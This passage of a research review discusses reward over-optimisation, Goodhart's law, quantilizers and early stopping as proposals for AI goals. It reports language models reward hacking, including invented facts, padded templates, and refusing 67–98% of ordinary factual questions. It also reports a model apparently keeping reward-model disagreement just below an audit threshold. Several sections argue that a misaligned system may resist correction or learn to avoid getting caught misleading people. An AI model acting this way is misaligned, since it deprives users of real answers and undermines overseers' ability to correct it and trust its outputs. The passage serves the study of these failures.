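M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They give no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Even if the comparisons revealed the rewards of these responses exactly, the gain could not exceed the expected maximum of zero and about 2pM draws from a bell curve centred on zero. By the same kind of calculation, this expected maximum is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

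The bound for the coin-flipping classifiers, √(ln m / 2n), has the same form, with σ as the standard deviation of one classifier's score. Unlike the winning classifier's lead, which was pure luck, the winning response's lead is real reward, but only for responses that the comparisons cover.

Suppose p is 0.01 and M is 300,000. Then 1 + 2pM is 6,001, whose logarithm is 8.7, so the bound stops rising at a budget of 8.7 nats and a gain of 4.2σ. The table shows the results for other amounts of data with the same p.

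| Comparisons | Budget at which the bound stops rising | Highest possible gain | Best-of-n that uses this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ | n ≈ 34 |
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.9σ | n ≈ 165 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ | n ≈ 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.17σ | n ≈ 16,000 |
| 600,000 | 9.4 nats | 4.33σ | n ≈ 33,000 |

Doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 0.16σ, and raising it by 1σ would take about a hundred times as many comparisons.

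These figures are upper limits, so the actual gains may be smaller. To show that the bound has the right form, Aouad and colleagues describe a scheme that takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, which reveals their full ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this covers 774 responses. About eight of them are relevant to any one prompt, and the best of those is only about 1.4σ above average. The scheme's guaranteed gain comes within a factor of √2 of the upper limit only when the budget and the data are both very large. The same holds if the labels are noisy, because ranking the responses by their share of wins is still nearly correct.

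Past 8.7 nats the theorem's ceiling is flat, so a larger budget can't raise it, but the theorem doesn't predict that gold reward will fall either. In the scheme above, the score of a response is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so the average score and the average gold reward stay equal at any budget, just as Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment removed the disappointment in their problem. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows like ln(pM), since a smaller one wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The evidence for that risk comes from experiments with ordinary reward models, whose scores don't exactly match the expected gold reward given the comparisons.

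### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They had a language model write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired the answers, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each reward model.

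With clean labels, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak. For the smallest reward model, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The results were similar when an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty replaced best-of-n. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, the curve explained slightly less of the variation, 95% to 96%.

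The experiment is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in ln M fitted the smallest reward model almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Over this range of M, ln M only doubles, so it is hard to distinguish from its square root. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger reward models with clean labels. The gold rewards were not quite bell-shaped, so the fit does not depend on that assumption holding exactly.

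The law is harder to use for setting a budget. Aouad and colleagues chose the best n using the gold reward and did not test a budget calculated from M. That calculation would require p, the degree to which comparisons on one prompt help with another, which nobody has measured. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the budget for 300,000 comparisons would be 6.4 nats instead of 8.7. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human judges and with actual training of the language model to future work.

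### When more optimisation does no harm

A reward model can be wrong without causing a fall in answer quality. Wahi (2026) describes the simplest case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, where every score is too high by the same amount. The ranking of the answers is still right, so best-of-n with a larger n can only help. The same is true of any error that leaves the ranking unchanged.

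In general, the outcome depends on how true reward varies with the score, especially at the top. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a true reward that peaks at the 92nd percentile of the score and drops to zero at the top. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a random answer, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.32 for best-of-80 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000. If true reward had kept rising with the score, every increase in n would have helped.

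Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns in average true reward as n grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a decline from the start. The average has at most one turning point if true reward has at most one turning point as the score increases. Their theorem is too broad because it claims this for any bounded true reward. For example, suppose that true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 0.61 for n = 3, 0.09 for n = 100 and 0.68 for n = 2,000, before it falls again.

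Khalaf and colleagues saw several of the four patterns in practice, in one set of experiments. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. The rise and then fall in gold reward was more pronounced with flipped labels and more apparent with less data. In some runs the gold reward fell as soon as a second sample was added, so the best choice was n = 1. In others it stayed level or fell for a long time and then rose, so anyone who stopped at the first decline would have missed the later rise.

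The method for choosing n needs a set of answers that have both a reward model score and a true score, perhaps from a more expensive judge. It uses these scores to calculate the n at which the average true reward peaks. The answers serve as a validation set, so the method is only as reliable as the judge that provides the true scores.

### Too little data or the wrong measure

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in score was real. They define an index as

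1 − (gain in gold reward)/(gain in score)

with both rewards on a common scale. It is 0 if the whole gain is real and 1 if none of it is. For best-of-64, the index averaged 0.42 when the reward models had trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. This part of the error comes from having too little data, and more comparisons reduce it.

More comparisons don't correct a bias in the labels. Suppose that people's approval of an answer is its true quality plus an independent bias, such as a liking for confident wording, and that both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model would rank answers perfectly by approval, but only half of any gain in approval would be a gain in quality. At every amount of data, the ceiling on the gain in quality is 71% of what unbiased labels would allow. In the example with 300,000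 comparisons, the ceiling falls from 4.2σ to 2.9σ.

Experiments with a gold model can't detect this second kind of error, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. They mention a robot hand, trained on people's comparisons of videos, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

A reward model can also fail to measure something its labels reflect. Wang and colleagues trained language models with one to two billion parameters against two reward models of similar size, each built on a different model family. Neither reward model reliably scored correct answers above wrong ones, although the gold reward did. One scored invented details above honest uncertainty, and language models trained against it described nonexistent studies, laws and towns as real in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores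 to displays of diligence, and the language models trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

Both reward models were trained on the same comparisons, so the data alone did not determine which fault appeared. Wang and colleagues did not test whether adding more of the same comparisons would have removed either fault. It might not have, since the prompts seldom contained false premises or unanswerable questions.

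Developers increasingly use rewards that don't involve comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt. A language model acting as judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, about twenty times as expensive, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

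The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge may also be biased, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally, so it could not make them fall while the weaker judge's scores rose. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" but added little content.

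### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. A fixed template then earns its reward only on the steps that include the relevant criterion. The program uses the same criteria to score all the answers it compares with one another in a step, so their rewards remain comparable.

Between steps 400 and 600, removing about half of the criteria (dropout) raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science ones. The peak scores hardly changed on the medical questions, and the main benefit was a slower decline. On science, the score fell from 67.5% to about 46% without dropout, and from 69.8% to about 53% with it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have given a much better model than finishing the run with dropout.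 The stronger judge is expensive, but finding the peak requires only occasional checks with it.

Removing criteria individually works less well when a rubric contains redundant ones. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing them as a block raises this to 50%, and it improved the stronger judge's scores further. Removing 60% of the criteria individually was slightly worse than removing none. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than ordinary training.

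### Fresh judgements during training

Another remedy is to collect new judgements on the answers that the language model writes as training proceeds, and to replace the reward model at regular intervals. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing training over a distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold reward by βd · ln k. At the distance where a single round peaks, two rounds would raise the gain by 69%. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues warn that it must fail when k is large.

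Wang and colleagues tested random audits instead. For a small share of answers, the program replaced the reward model's score with the gold reward and subtracted a fine if the score had been much too high. They held constant the product of the audit rate and the size of the fine. The table shows how often separate judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Audits | Size of fine | Preferred to the starting model |
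|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% of answers | 20 | about 71% |
| 20% of answers | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, partly because a rare, large fine lets a few answers dominate an update. Auditing 5% of answers without fines gave 68.0%, so most of the benefit at that rate seems to come from the fines rather than the additional gold rewards.

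Auditing answers on which two reward models disagreed strongly did best, at 73.1%, but the audits covered about 8% of answers instead of the planned 5%. There was also weak evidence that the language model learned to keep the disagreement just below the level that triggered an audit. Two common remedies, penalising length (60.4%) and using the lower of two reward models' scores (61.4%), did worse than no audits.

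All these runs included a KL penalty, and without audits the gold reward levelled off instead of falling. The penalty prevented most of the harm, but 41% to 66% of the final gain in score was still not real, so the score was not a reliable measure of progress.

### Flatter solutions and better rewards

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. This steers training towards flat regions, much as flooding does. They argue that true quality seldom changes sharply between similar answers, so if a tiny change in the answer raises the score a lot, the reward model is probably wrong there. They prove a version of this for continuous outputs, but text is discrete.

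With a reward model trained on comparisons, a three-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of contests against reference answers, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% without regularisation. The advantage was smaller for smaller models.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using two kinds of reward. One came from a language model judge that was given the correct answer. The other came from a simple rule that checked the final answer and its format. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

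| Regularisation | Trained with the judge | Trained with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, training against the judge almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. A smaller model trained the same way filled its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags, which earned high scores. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage, but the resulting model was still less accurate than one trained on the rule without regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues note that their penalty does not help if the reward model is wrong across a wide, flat region, and could then draw training towards the error.

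## Early stopping and satisficing as proposals for the goals of AI systems

Any measurable goal for an AI system is likely to be a proxy, whether it is a reward model's score, a company's profit or the time people spend on a website. If pursuing a proxy goes wrong in the same way as overfitting, the methods that reduce overfitting in classifiers might also make AI systems safer. Researchers have proposed versions of early stopping and satisficing for this purpose. Critics argue that a wrong goal differs from a noisy sample in important ways.

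### Overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses G for the goal and M for the measure that someone optimises in its place. In supervised learning, G is minus the test loss and M is minus the training loss, so a model overfits when training raises M but lowers G. In science policy, G might be the quality of research and M the number of citations.

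Goodhart's law is usually taken to mean only that a measure stops being informative once it becomes a target. In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a strong version, in which optimising a measure effectively enough makes the thing it stands for worse in absolute terms. Preparing pupils for standardised tests may teach them more at first, but eventually test practice displaces other learning. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the optimiser's curse can't explain such a decline, since it accounts only for the gap between the measure and the goal.

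Sohl-Dickstein also suggested applying the remedies from machine learning to institutions. A small charge for every email would act as regularisation, and unannounced test dates would add noise. A ban on election news in the last 48 hours before a vote would be a kind of early stopping. He also listed two opposite remedies, reducing capacity, for example by capping campaign spending, and increasing it, because very large networks can fit their training data without making wild predictions elsewhere. He warned against blindly increasing the capacity of institutions with the wrong aims.

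The analogy with network training has a weakness. Once a very large network has fitted every label exactly, it cannot reduce its squared loss on the training data any further, whereas a system rewarded for profit or approval may never reach such an end point. The system's actions also affect things that its reward leaves out, so extra capacity can increase the damage.

### When a proxy turns harmful

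El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and ask what happens to G as someone selects more and more strictly on M. When G and ξ are independent, the effect on G depends on how likely very large errors are.

Suppose that in a large set of plans, half are good (value 1) and half are useless (value 0). An evaluator scores each plan with an independent error of standard deviation 0.5 and keeps the highest-scoring plans. The table shows the share of kept plans that are good under three error distributions. As x increases in equal steps, the chance of an error above x shrinks by a larger factor each time for bell-shaped errors, by the same factor each time for exponential errors, and eventually only as 1/x³ for power-law errors.

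| Plans kept | Bell-shaped errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best half | 84.1% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| Best 10% | 98.9% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Best 1% | 99.9% | 94.4% | 86.0% |
| Best 0.1% | over 99.9% | 94.4% | 72.2% |
| Best 0.01% | over 99.9% | 94.4% | 61.3% |
| Best one in a million | over 99.9% | 94.4% | 52.5% |

To score 3, a useless plan needs an error of 3, while a good plan needs only 2. With bell-shaped errors, an error above 3 is about 30,000 times rarer than one above 2, so almost every plan with such a score is good. With power-law errors, an error above 3 is only about three times rarer, and at higher scores the difference nearly disappears. The very highest scores then reflect luck alone, so choosing the plan with the highest score is no better than choosing at random.

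El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for other goals. When the goal and the error are both bell-shaped, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter, as in the previous section, although the correlation between M and G among the selected options shrinks very slowly towards zero. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the goal improves and then falls back to the average it would have without any selection. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, strict selection works very well.

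This problem doesn't show up under mild selection. When the evaluator keeps the best half, power-law errors give the best result of the three, because most of them are small. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors: keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal over all options. With ρ = 0.99, that fraction is 14%, and keeping only the best 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from an approximation for small errors and can be far too cautious. In the example, ρ is 0.71, so the rule would exclude any selection, yet keeping the best 10% raises the share of good plans from 50% to 95%.

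In this example, the final outcome can be worse than a random choice only if the errors are larger where the goal is worse. Independent errors do not have this effect, however heavy their tails. Suppose the useless plans have power-law errors and the good plans have bell-shaped errors with the same standard deviation. The share of good plans is then 96% among the top 10%, 86% among the top 1%, 30% among the top 0.1%, and almost zero among the top 0.01%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of this kind in which the goal falls without bound, even though the error averages zero at every value of the goal.

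They also simulated a recommendation system whose users come to like whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this effect, but its correlation with the goal was 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Suppose that G and ξ are jointly bell-shaped, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options with a measure above a high threshold m, the goal then averages about

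(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m

This is negative only if c is below −a, in which case M and G are negatively correlated from the start. So a bell-shaped proxy can't start out helpful and become harmful later. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors coincide with low values of the goal, the goal falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the heaviness of the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm the proxy does.

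### Goals that leave something out

When resources are limited, an AI system that pursues an incomplete proxy for what people value can reduce the things the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, such as a website's advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. More of each is better, but the attributes compete for resources, and the system's proxy covers only some of them. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the system could take a little more from it and raise the proxy further.

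For example, let the total value of the website be the sum of the four attributes, and let the sum of their squares be at most 100. The site starts with revenue and engagement at 3, and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 18. The system maximises revenue plus engagement, with no attribute allowed below zero. If it keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal to well-being, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. Stopping there would give the best possible total. If the system continues, the total falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the other two at zero.

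Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which such harm has no limit. Suppose that, for every level of value, the set of feasible states that reach that level is compact (bounded and containing its boundary). Then optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised without this guaranteed loss.

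Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition is too weak, because the attributes may have minimum values that prevent the harm. In one of Neth's examples, happiness x and beauty y must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. A system that maximises only happiness ends with a total of about 4.25, which is worse than starting values of 3 and 3 (total 6) but better than 2 and 2 (total 4). Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every case with a limit on how bad things can get, and a proxy can do harm in those cases.

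Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and that every feasible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy must leave people worse off than before. The website meets the condition, because without any community well-being its total can't exceed 17.3. The condition is plausible wherever the proxy omits something valuable, but it concerns only the end of the process and does not predict when the decline begins.

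*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to AI systems whose goals include every attribute that people care about, and finds conditions under which a proxy can still lead to catastrophe.

### Why a threshold does not make an agent mild

The simplest way to stop short of the maximum is to satisfice. The online entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser would paint the car and stop. But suppose the system gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add no utility, but the system can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it can keep using resources to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 and beyond.

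A better version accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. A mild plan can pass, but so can one that uses enormous resources to reach 0.99999999. Building a second system that maximises the probability would also pass, and might be an easy way to complete the task. Like the satisficer that took the first acceptable classifier in the pool of a thousand, this one makes a choice that depends on the order in which it considers its options.

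Mild optimisation also differs from low impact. An agent told to keep its side effects small could try as hard as possible to reduce them to zero, and so exploit any flaw in how its designers measure them. The entry recommends combining a small task, a penalty for impact and mild optimisation, so that none of the three has to withstand extreme optimisation alone.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed replacing the threshold with a random choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designers choose a base distribution of ordinary actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q (the best 1% if q = 0.01), in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

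The safety guarantee comes from restricting the choice to a fraction q of the base distribution, which makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause a disaster one time in 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 1,000. A maximiser has no such limit, because the action with the highest expected utility could be the disastrous one. Taylor showed that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy that keeps expected harm within this bound.

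Every row of the table of plans above describes a quantilizer. When the errors follow a power law, a moderate q clearly does better than a very small one. Quantilizing is closely related to a KL budget. The system in the previous section that gave only the top-scoring 1% of its former answers was a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, applied the idea to an agent that sees a false reward in some states. Their agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 200 states have a truly high reward and 10 worthless ones falsely show the maximum. A maximiser goes to one of the 10, while the quantilizing agent does so only 4.8% of the time. They prove that the average loss is close to zero when corrupt states are a small enough fraction of all states. Randomising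 helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser prefers. They note that it would achieve nothing if the environment had placed the corrupt states at random.

Quantilizing also addresses the problem of a satisficer that builds a maximiser. If building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will seldom do it, even if the expected utility is high. But people already hand many problems to powerful optimisers, so doing so may not be unlikely under a distribution based on human behaviour.

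The guarantee is also only useful if ordinary actions are rarely harmful. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) questions whether this holds for general, autonomous tasks, where even ordinary actions can have complicated long-term effects. The assumption is more plausible for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. Finding a plan that people would think of only once in a million times requires a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows a millionfold increase in harm.

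Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and a person would take each one 10% of the time. A person would take all ten only once in ten billion attempts. If each step ranks in the best 10%, a quantilizer that chooses every step separately with q = 0.1 takes all ten every time. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but then the designers need a trustworthy distribution over whole plans.

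### A stopping rule for reinforcement learning

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for early stopping that provably prevents a decline in the true reward. The rule requires an estimate of how far the proxy reward can differ from the true one. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, determines how often it takes each action in each state, and these frequencies can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The expected reward is then a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward function has a fixed direction in which expected reward increases fastest. The angle between two such directions measures how much the rewards disagree.

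The possible points form a solid with flat faces. Training first moves in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, this also increases the true reward. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and this new direction may start to lower the true reward.

Suppose that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, and that training now moves at an angle φ to the proxy's uphill direction. In the worst case, the true uphill direction lies on the other side, at an angle of φ + θ to the movement. The true reward could fall once this exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when

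cos φ < sin θ

Here cos φ is the proxy's current gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of the gain from moving straight uphill. With θ = 30 degrees, training stops when this fraction falls below 50%. With θ = 60 degrees, it stops below 87%, so a poorly understood proxy allows very little optimisation. If the rate of gain falls throughout training, this stopping point gives the best worst-case result on the path.

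Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds with at most a few hundred states. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The rule prevented every decline, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops training as soon as any of the possible true rewards might fall.

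Critics therefore suspect that the rule would stop training too soon to be useful. In one example, a video game agent earns the proxy reward by moving right. Training at first makes the agent more likely to fall into a pit, and it learns to jump only later. If the agent had to allow for the possibility that falling is good, it would stop training before it learned to jump. Karwowski and colleagues' rule avoids this problem if the bound on θ excludes rewards that favour falling, but then the designers must already know a good deal about the true reward. They can estimate θ from expert judgements, for example, but if their estimate is too low, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule.

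Neth describes a less demanding procedure called "chill optimization", which is to pursue the proxy until things start to get worse, then stop, build a better proxy and repeat. This resembles stopping training at the lowest validation loss. The procedure requires someone to notice whether the true value is rising or falling, which is difficult when effects take years to appear or have several causes. It also requires an AI system that lets people switch it off.

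### A limit without a known breaking point

Maier and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from the work on heavy-tailed errors. They argue that nobody can write down everything people want, so nobody can calculate how the error in a proxy is distributed or when further optimisation will become harmful. For general-purpose AI, the error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out. They therefore treat eventual harm as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it can't be optimised further.

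Being unable to predict the breaking point is not enough on its own to justify a limit. Engineers can't predict when a classifier will start to overfit either, but they can watch the validation loss and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Maier and colleagues' argument therefore also depends on the claim that the failure may be irreversible. They expect a capable system with the wrong goal to resist correction, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. If it can do so before people notice the problem, they may not be able to go back.

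Even so, the argument doesn't show where to set the limit. If the breaking point is unknown, we can't tell how large a safety margin is enough, and any given limit might come too late or far too early. The theorems also don't establish that severe harm is the default, because they cover only particular distributions, and the worst outcomes in the cases above required errors linked to the goal. Such a link is plausible when a proxy omits something valuable that competes for the same resources, but estimating its strength requires evidence about the particular system.

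Restricting capacity also does not reliably prevent overfitting. The experiments on double descent showed that a medium-sized network can overfit more than either a small or a very large one.

### Errors with an adversary behind them

In ordinary overfitting, nobody arranges the errors to mislead the model. A wrong label on a photograph of a cat stays the same whatever the network learns. But many familiar cases of Goodhart's law involve people who respond to the measure, such as website owners who change their pages to rank higher in a search engine.

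Demski and Garrabrant call this adversarial Goodhart and explain that it is hard to detect at low levels of optimisation. An adversary has reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating the proxy, and one that arises from the system's own optimisation may not appear until that optimisation is powerful. A good score on held-out tests is then weak evidence about what will happen after deployment, and a rule that stops optimisation when the score declines may stop it too late.

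Quantilizers offer a partial reply. Their bound holds even if an adversary decides which actions are harmful, as long as the base distribution's average harm stays low. *Mild optimization* describes quantilizing as the best response to this kind of adversary. But the reply fails if the adversary can also make ordinary actions more harmful. Demski and Garrabrant raise the related question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Choosing at random from a large heap of apples is safe if only one is rotten, but someone has to know that only one is rotten.

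### Whether the wanted goal comes first

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, raises an objection that applies even without an adversary. Byrnes considers a future AI system in which one process learns how the world works and another uses rewards to adjust what the system wants. If the reward contains errors, the second process gradually teaches the system to want whatever exploits them. An obvious remedy is to stop adjusting the system's desires after a certain time while letting it continue to learn about the world.

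Early stopping helps a classifier when the useful pattern is simpler than the noise, or at least faster to learn. For it to help with goals in the same way, a system would have to want what its designers intended first and only later learn to exploit errors in the reward. Byrnes doubts that this order is typical. Suppose people punish a system when they catch it misleading them. The designers want it to learn "don't be misleading", but "don't get caught being misleading" fits the rewards better. Both rules require the system to model what other people believe, so the intended rule is not obviously simpler. Byrnes expects the system to learn the unintended rule first because it is directly connected to people's visible annoyance.

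If that is right, there is no good moment to stop. The two-direction regression had a similar problem when all the signal was in the weak direction. Weight decay and dropout don't solve the problem, because they also favour whatever is simpler or easier to learn.

John Wentworth presented the opposite view in *Alignment by Default* (2020). He argued that a model of human values may be simpler than a detailed model of how the designers collect their data, even though the data-collection model predicts the rewards more accurately. Noise in training might then favour the model of human values. General results about early stopping can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on which concepts are simple for a particular system. Byrnes's example is a reason to doubt that a system will always learn the intended concept, but it doesn't show that it never will. An experiment would have to compare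 a system's honesty where people can check it with its honesty where they can't, at several points during training.

Byrnes thinks that stopping some changes and allowing others is more promising than stopping them all at once. In Byrnes's account of compassion, people learn how to react to others mainly when those others are present, and don't unlearn it when they are absent. Byrnes uses this to explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even though they often could without consequences. An AI system might likewise adjust certain desires only in situations where its reward is reliable, but its designers would need to know which situations those are.

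Stopping too soon also has dangers. The system's final desires may depend on accidents, such as the order of its experiences. More seriously, its concepts keep changing as it learns about the world. A system that wants "human flourishing" may have only a rough idea of what that means and apply it badly to technologies and ways of life that did not exist during training. People faced with a new case can consult their moral reactions again, but Byrnes argues the system would have no access to those reactions.

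A commenter on Byrnes's essay replies that language models can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral questions, using what they learned from human writing and later training. The commenter thinks much of morality comes from culture rather than from innate reactions, so a system could learn it from text. Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply. He points out that human writing already includes many people's reactions to science fiction, so good answers about imaginary futures don't show how a system would handle something truly new.
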